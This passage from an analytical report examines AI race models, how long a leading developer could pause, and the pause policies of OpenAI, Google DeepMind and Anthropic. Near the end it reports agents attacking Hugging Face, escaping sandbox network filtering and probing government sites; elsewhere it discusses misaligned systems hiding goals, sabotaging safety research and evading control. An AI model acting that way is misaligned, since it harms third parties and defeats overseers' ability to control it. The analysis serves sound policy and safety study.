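| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team is most tempted to cut corners when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. Without that information, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

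A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. Weak teams seldom win, so they lose little by making a win more dangerous. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous if the top two teams are close together. If µ is large, that is more likely than every team being weak.

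Disaster can be less likely when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams and both *e* and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second.

Extra teams usually add risk. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), which in the table falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, each one's chance of winning shrinks as teams are added, so it has less to lose by making a win unsafe. But extra teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because it is very unlikely that all five are weak.

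*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry into more firms makes it more dangerous. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and a larger share goes to speed when there are more firms. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects to be worse off for achieving it.

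### Uncertain winners and misjudged leads

Real races are less predictable than one in which the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the Δ/*e* of the basic model.

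Developers gain less from cutting corners in an indecisive race, so both sides are more careful. The argument for secrecy is also weaker in such a race. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is riskier than private information only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. They expect *m* to be low while nobody knows how to build a technology and to rise as the way to build it becomes clearer.

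A state can also be wrong about whether it is ahead. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly in response, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to argue that states take more risks when they privately believe they are behind. The case is better evidence about speed than about safety, because the figures are for missiles rather than precautions. AI developers could easily make a similar mistake, because they cannot test their rivals' unreleased models.

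### Followers with little to lose

In the basic model, a large lead is always safe because the follower can't win and does no harm by losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they either deploy what they have or wait. A state that deploys a system at the limit of its knowledge runs a higher risk of disaster than one that deploys a system it has already mastered. The follower can also deploy, and might win or cause a disaster while still behind.

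A simplified example shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, but deploying an untested system now gives it a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. If a disaster is worth −1, losing is worth −*e* and winning is worth 0, then waiting is worth −*e* and gambling is worth −0.1 − 0.7*e*, so the follower gambles if *e* is more than a third.

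If the follower catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, this cuts the risk of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%. A tie can therefore be safer than a moderate lead, provided enmity is high and the follower's older technology has a reasonable chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

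The leader may also take more risks when it fears a reckless follower, because winning quickly would end the race before the follower caused a disaster. It could instead share some of its knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that if being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

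*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a lead can make the follower more reckless. In the basic model, a disaster harms the loser too, but never by more than losing the race would at maximum enmity. In this paper's model, the harm from a disaster, *C*, can exceed the whole benefit of winning. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but its system is completely safe if it does. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster.

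When *C* = 2, the winner gets everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of their two levels, their formulas make both a mutual pause and a mutual race stable for equally capable states, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it prefers to pause whatever the follower does, but the follower prefers to race because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6% (0.38 × 0.15), compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause. The follower would join the pause only if *C* were above about 3.6.

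These results depend heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all risk. They also assume that each state chooses once and cannot revise its choice, but real developers can change their plans when they see what a rival is doing.

### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between these two. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

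A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, the extra growth in each one's profits is therefore (1 − *g*)(α − β), and a firm's own extra speed contributes (1 − *g*)α. What the firms do depends on how these compare with the risk of disaster per unit of time:

- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two equally capable firms will not pace forever.
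- If it is between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is ½, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could end up either pacing or racing. If the leader expects its rival to pace after drawing level, it slows down, lets the rival catch up, and both stay safe from then on. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.340 to it and racing 0.345, so it races. The leader in this model gives up its whole lead to get a lasting slowdown, whereas in the basic model it needs the lead to stay safe. When safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

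Letting firms respond to each other's choices also reverses the result on information. In the basic model, teams choose only once, so knowing more about a rival can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them enforce restraint. When firms can respond, secrecy delays that response. If firms can hide new models for a time *L*, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. With *g* at ½, hiding models for four months would give it a lead worth two months of full-speed progress, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. AI companies do change course in response to each other, so the case for openness is stronger here than the case for secrecy.

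### Safety work that also helps capability

In all these models, safety reduces speed or power. Some safety work may reduce them less than assumed, or even make a system more useful. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only *k* in the basic model, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*), again up to 1. With *k* at ½, the leader in the first example, with a lead of 0.2, chooses a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, every team chooses full safety and the size of the lead stops mattering. *AI 2027* assumes a substantial loss of speed, since Safer-1 speeds up research much less than the model it replaces.

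A modest improvement in a technology's safety can also raise the total risk by leading rival states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. In a low-enmity example from Stafford and colleagues, both states can hold back their most powerful systems when the risk of disaster per attempt is above about 20%, but they always deploy them when it is below about 17%.

### Experiments and war games

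*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but added to their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After the fifth round, each race had a 20% chance of ending after every round.

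Both preregistered hypotheses failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just done so.

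The evidence for an effect of the opponent's last move is much stronger than the evidence for an effect of the lead. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not statistically significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment provides little evidence about races in which a disaster would harm both sides.

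*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game and on versions with up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the task without changing the game could change their choices. Simulated races of this kind are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave.

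War games are more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Intelligence Rising*, people play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a losing side often used military force to stop the other side from deploying its system.

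These findings come from structured interviews with the three lead facilitators, who described recurring patterns but did not count how often each occurred. The games were not designed to compare large leads with small ones, so they can't show whether a longer lead would have made the companies more careful.

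## How long a leader can pause before rivals draw level

A longer lead may or may not make a developer more careful, but it does limit how long a careful developer can stop. Suppose the leader halts work on more capable systems and carries on with its safety research. It can do this until the nearest rival that keeps going draws level, so

longest pause = rival's catch-up time − any margin the leader wants to keep.

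If the leader is 8 points ahead when it pauses and its rival gains 2 points a month, the catch-up time is four months. A leader that wants to resume one month before the rival draws level can pause for three months.

A leader can pause until the first rival that is still advancing catches up, and that rival isn't always the one with the smallest capability gap. A company 6 points behind that gains 1 point a month catches up in six months, while one 8 points behind that gains 2 points a month catches up in four.

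### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *D* months, it makes *sD* months' worth of progress. An equally fast rival makes *D* months' worth, so the slowdown costs

(1 − *s*) × *D* months of lead.

A developer with a four-month lead can pause for four months, work at half speed for eight months or work at three-quarters speed for 16 months before rivals draw level. Each option delays the leader by four months. A slowdown spreads that delay over several systems, whereas a full pause puts all of it on one.

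Developers with different amounts of compute seldom move equally fast. If the leader normally gains *a* points a month and the rival gains *b*, a gap of *g* points lasts

*g* / (*b* − *sa*) months,

provided the rival is faster than the slowed-down leader. The table shows how long an 8-point gap lasts when the leader's normal speed is 2 points a month.

| Rival's speed | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed | Leader goes at full speed |
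|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 8 months | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 2 points a month | 4 months | 8 months | Indefinitely |
| 3 points a month | 2.7 months | 4 months | 8 months |

If the rival has too little compute to gain more than 1 point a month, the leader can permanently halve its speed without its lead shrinking. A rival that gains 3 points a month will overtake the leader within eight months, even if the leader never slows down.

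These calculations assume that speeds stay constant and that the pause doesn't affect the rival. A rival whose own AI is speeding up its research will catch up sooner. A rival that learns from the leader will catch up later, because it has less to copy once the leader stops. In the earlier example of copying, this increased the time to catch up from four months to five and a half. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

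In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's two-month lead is gone two months after the vote. This roughly fits the equal-speed version, though OpenBrain also goes back to a weaker model.

How long a real developer can pause depends mostly on who else pauses. In May 2026 Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI could have paused alone for about two months before Google caught up. If all the American developers had paused together, they could have stopped for seven or eight months, which was China's lag. Both figures are historical lags between released models, so the actual limits could be shorter or longer.

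### Early or late

If a rival is equally fast, a one-month pause shortens the leader's lead by a month, no matter when the leader pauses. But a month contains more progress as AI speeds up research. When AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.5, a month contains six weeks of progress at the ordinary pace, and when it multiplies the pace by 25, more than two years. A leader that pauses a month too long because it overestimated its lead will end up slightly behind if it pauses early and very far behind if it pauses late.

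The argument for delaying a pause is that AI also speeds up safety research. Suppose it makes this research twice as fast now and ten times as fast in two years. A three-month pause is then worth six months of unaided work if the leader takes it now and 30 months if it waits two years. Waiting also lets researchers study systems closer to the ones they are worried about.

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2040*, recommend waiting before pausing. According to *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary of their plan, the developer keeps going until its systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research from people. It then spends most of its lead making those systems trustworthy, and finally lets them do almost all the work of building their successors, a step Greenblatt and Larsen call the handoff.

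They would not normally wait longer than that. A still smarter system could produce safety research faster, but they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck, because people would have to check the research before relying on it.

A leading developer would keep some of its lead for after it hands control to AI systems, because those systems will need time to proceed safely. If safe development runs at 80% of the rival's speed, the rival will need five months to close each month of lead the developer has kept.

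Waiting makes sense only if the danger before the stopping point is fairly low. The summary adds this assumption, which the roadmap does not state explicitly. Until the handoff, the developer would rely on *control*, meaning monitoring and restrictions that prevent a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that control may fail before the stopping point and that continuing would then be a substantial risk. They guess that the total risk is still lowest if the developer accepts some of this risk early to have more time later. The gain from faster safety research is also uncertain, because a misaligned system might sabotage the work, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

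*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a related objection to Google's safety plan, which adds stricter protections once systems become capable enough. The plan works only if capabilities improve without large jumps and developers still have time to respond when a dangerous capability appears. A jump like the one Mythos Preview made in hacking could carry a developer well past the point where it intended to stop.

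Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down earlier in some circumstances. One is when a developer has a large enough lead that it has time to stop twice, though they think such a lead is unlikely. Another is when security is poor. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, they say, an early slowdown is "basically free", because Chinese developers slow down too. American companies could then advance only as fast as China would on its own, and save the full pause for later. In the formula, this means setting *s* to *b*/*a*, the speed that keeps the gap constant.

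A leader doesn't always have to choose between pausing early and pausing late. How much of its lead it would lose by slowing down now depends on how much its rivals rely on copying it, which nobody has measured well.

### What a given number of months could achieve

*AI 2040* sorts its strategies by how much people are willing to do, which largely determines how much time they get. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls Plan C "Burn the Lead" for short.

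| Strategy | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments, which agree to slow down | About a decade |
| Plan B | The American government, which sabotages rival projects | As long as the sabotage delays them |
| Plan C | The leading company, which spends its lead | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| Plan D | At most the leading company's safety staff | Whatever they can do while the company races |

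Greenblatt and Larsen write that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, even though the plan assumes a responsible company that is willing to slow down for several months. They still recommend it as the best use of a short lead, but they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

The AI systems would still have competitors after the handoff. If they have found a way to align AI that takes few extra resources, they could share it with the other developers. If safe development still takes many more resources, rivals in a hurry won't adopt it, and the leader's systems will have to stay ahead of those rivals or stop them through regulation or sabotage. Greenblatt and Larsen would therefore use some AI labour during the pause to gain more time. For example, AI systems could improve the technology for verifying compliance with an international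 agreement, or demonstrate the risks to governments that are not yet worried.

Holden Karnofsky considered a similar company four years earlier, in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). He calls his method *nearcasting*, which means working out what to do if AI transforms the world very soon, while everything else is much as it is today. His fictional company, Magma, expects to be able to build AI this powerful within a year. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy one.

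Karnofsky notes in a footnote that six months to two years is only how far Magma's competitors are behind, not a deadline for finishing everything. Magma can try to stay ahead while events take longer to play out. It first slows down to work on alignment and security. If it becomes confident that some powerful systems are safe, it tries to make up the lost time by deploying them widely and using them to build better ones, so that careful developers keep their advantage over careless ones.

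Karnofsky lists ways this could fail. If it does, he thinks Magma might have to ask governments to suppress dangerous projects elsewhere, by force if necessary. As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe, on the grounds that someone else's would be worse. He wants a high bar for that decision, because any developer is likely to be biased towards believing the world is better off if it goes first.

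Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks a few months would probably not be enough. Developers can't simply test for misalignment, fix it and test again, because a misaligned system may hide its goals. He also expects that they will have to pause several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. A four-month lead would allow four one-month pauses. Safe systems may also take longer to train.

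He estimates that alignment will probably take more than a year. He told 80,000 Hours that even a decade would probably be too short if people did all the research. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers of human ability, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, would need only a few years. These guesses are based largely on how long hard problems usually take, and he acknowledges that other researchers' views vary widely. If he is right, neither of the pauses worked out above for 2026 would be long enough, even if every American developer paused.

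### Making the lead longer

The American government could try to lengthen the lead before anyone uses it to pause, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes in a 2026 report. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that this gives it a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold, which IFP thinks would add several months. Stopping distillation might add about seven more months, according to an American industry estimate. IFP says the lead could grow to over two years in the best case.

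That best case looks optimistic. Adding the seven months for distillation to the other eight gives 15, so chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more. The seven-month figure is also questionable, because it comes from companies that want the government to act against distillation, and Interconnects doubts that distillation matters that much.

IFP proposes using the longer lead for "pacing" rather than a complete pause. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. In the arithmetic above, pacing is a slowdown with a fairly high *s*, so it would use up a lead slowly.

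### Mistakes about the lead and about the danger

A leader may not know how long its lead is, and its rivals' speed may change during the pause. Leaving a margin for error helps, but a large margin uses up most of a short lead. If a leader knows only that its rival is between two and six months behind, the safe choice is to pause for two months. If the rival is in fact six months behind, the leader loses four months it could have spent on safety.

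A leader that overestimates its lead has more time to notice the mistake if it slows down than if it stops. Suppose it believes that it is four months ahead of an equally fast rival but is really only three months ahead. A full pause uses up the lead in three months, while half speed uses it up in six. Better intelligence about rivals would also help. IFP recommends that American agencies track where foreign developers have large amounts of compute and what they use it for.

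Evidence of danger may also come too late. If a misaligned system hides its goals, the developer may continue at full speed until its lead is gone or the system is too capable to stop. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan partly avoids this because the pause begins when the system reaches a certain level of capability, whether or not anyone has caught it misbehaving. But the developer still has to recognise that level. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* points out that tests can miss a dangerous capability, and that someone has to decide correctly which level is dangerous.

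### Commercial pressure

A company might give up on a pause before any rival has caught up. Greenblatt and Larsen expect chief executives to push hard to stay ahead. Even the responsible company in Plan C is biased towards continuing development, and will accept a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning.

A company that halts research on new models can keep selling its existing ones, and it could use the spare chips to serve more customers. This would bring in money for a while, but customers can leave as soon as a rival has a better product. Kokotajlo suggests requiring all companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research. No American company would then lose customers to another for being the only one to slow down.

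Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss a pause with no limit, in which the leader lets itself be overtaken, puts all its resources into safety research, and gives the results to whoever is in front. This would also show governments that it was serious. They call this "self immolation" and think it quite unlikely that a company would choose it. The new leaders might also ignore the safety methods, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this objection could be self-serving. They find it quite plausible that giving up the lead will look obviously right in hindsight.

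### Safety measures that cost only days

Many safety measures cost far less than a pause. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. He puts the cost of testing at about $25 million, or 0.1% of his low estimate for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that 1% was more realistic after including staff, complexity and delay. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

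A 2% cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Alexander values the tenfold advantage at one to two years of lead. If lead grows with the logarithm of compute, the loss in months is

(12 to 24) × log₁₀(10 / 9.8) = 0.1 to 0.2,

or about three to six days. With IFP's eight months for the same advantage, which is closer to the measured gap, it is about two days. Even if the measures cost 10%, as Alexander considers in case he is badly wrong, the loss by his own figures is between two and five weeks.

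Selling advanced chips to China matters far more. Alexander warned that it could shrink the American advantage in new compute to about twofold. If the total advantage fell from tenfold to twofold, the same formula would give a loss of 8 to 17 months. The United States has since approved sales of one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, though IFP still puts the overall advantage at about tenfold.

Alexander also thinks safety rules could lengthen the lead. Better security protects a company's weights from Chinese spies as well as from its own AI, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

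These figures are a response to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China. They don't show that a leader can safely pause, since each month of a pause shortens its lead, however large its compute advantage. Alexander doesn't claim that it can, and notes that most people who discuss a pause want every country to take part. A delay of a few weeks could also matter between American companies that are only two months apart, although a law that applied to all of them would slow them all.

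### Removing the limit

A leader can pause only until a rival that keeps working catches up, so it can pause for longer if its closest rivals join it. Karnofsky suggests that Magma make deals with similar companies, ranging from sharing information to a full merger. If these companies own shares in Magma, they gain when it succeeds and have less reason to overtake it. Once the closest rival has joined, the pause can last until the next one catches up. If every leading American company had merged in May 2026, the possible pause would have grown from about two months to seven or eight.

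Going further requires an agreement that includes China and lets each side check that the other has slowed down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes how the plan would do this. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the large amounts of power that big data centres use. Nearly all the chips would then go to sites that both countries' auditors could inspect. According to 80,000 Hours, the verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and later add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

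If every known developer is under the same ceiling, the pause can last until a hidden project catches up, which would take a decade or more. The agreement might not last that long. Alexander points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but had expired by 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Training also gets cheaper every year. Once a few scattered supercomputers are enough to build a dangerous AI, inspectors will no longer be able to find every project.

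If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and each month of lead would represent far more progress. Plan A therefore requires that data centres built after the agreement be easy to destroy. In one version, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

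Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

The inspection technology does not exist yet, and Alexander estimates it would take one to two years to get ready. A leader that waited until it saw signs of danger would probably lose its lead before the inspectors had their equipment. If the two governments wanted a deal sooner, IFP expects they would have to rely largely on their intelligence agencies to detect cheating.

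## What developers have promised and done about pausing ahead of rivals

Without an enforceable agreement, a pause depends on what companies have promised and what they are willing to do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published voluntary safety policies that make some allowance for how their rivals behave, but each company can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI has done the most in practice. It halted training of some of its best models twice in 2026, for up to two weeks.

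### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI worried that a close race late in development would leave no time for safety precautions.

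OpenAI's promise applies only when another project is ahead. In that case, the two-year condition may no longer be much of an obstacle, since Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. But OpenAI would also have to accept that the other project was safe and shared its values, and companies rarely think that of their main competitor.

It is also unclear whether the promise still holds. The Charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the principles OpenAI published that April omit the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside.

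### Exceptions for careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

As an exception, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. A follower can use this exception, but a developer that is alone at the Critical level can't, because no rival has such a system yet.

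Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. The February 2025 version recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework has no tests like OpenAI's for when a rival's conduct justifies doing less.

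### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of model capability would require. If the safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This requirement applied regardless of what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

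Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, replaces it with an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The ones that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, a term that roughly means either of two things:

- The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
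- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so the appendix now matters in practice. It based this judgment on the progress it expects rather than the progress it has observed.

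Anthropic has promised that if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", so it could resume without that argument while still ahead. Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead in months.

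If competitors do have such models or soon will, Anthropic must delay only when it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for their own safety. It must then match or exceed their precautions. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This is true whether Anthropic is slightly ahead or slightly behind, though it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The present race may well be one of those cases, because the leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable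 model.

| Policy | Duty when the company leads | Duty when it is level or behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | None | Stop competing and assist, if the project ahead is safe, value-aligned and close to success |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one | The same, but it may weaken them if a rival lacks comparable ones, while staying more protective than that rival |
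| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | Follow its protocols, though this may depend on others | The same |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant | Delay to match competitors, but only if all the relevant ones are demonstrably safe |

### The argument over Anthropic's change

In its defence, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. It writes that if a careful company stopped while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing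 ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

A staff member's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old promise was less firm than it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

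Many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of them now think every lab's safety commitments are worthless, and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The criticism intensified in November, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February decision. The signers include safety researchers, people who want AI to develop faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

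Anthropic is right that a lone pause gives careless rivals time to catch up. But it gave up its promise to pause because of what competitors might do, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". If earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic back out when others failed to follow, it could have kept the commitment and used that exception when needed. The new policy does at least give outsiders a more accurate account of what Anthropic will do.

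### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face during research that should have been contained. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had slowed model development in response.

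As part of the slowdown, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, pending smaller tests. OpenAI was moving jobs involving Astra to more secure systems, starting with safety research, and many that hadn't yet moved were also still on hold.

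OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI will still need that extra computing power long after the two weeks are over.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent training on an information-retrieval task got through a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and reached a public chatbot on the internet, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff intervened three minutes later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the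 service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent escaped and planned a new one with more alignment work.

This pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the two announcements together, which makes the government incidents look like the cause. But in its own account in November, OpenAI attributed the pause to the network escape.

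Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI has since said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it gave no figure. There is no public measurement of how either pause changed its position, and rankings of released models aren't enough to determine this. OpenAI was second to Anthropic in November, but Anthropic already had the best public model in June, before either pause. An eleven-day stop could also be too short to detect given the normal gap between releases.

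For the same reason, it isn't clear that these were pauses by a leader. OpenAI may have had better in-house models than any of Anthropic's, or it may have been behind when it stopped.

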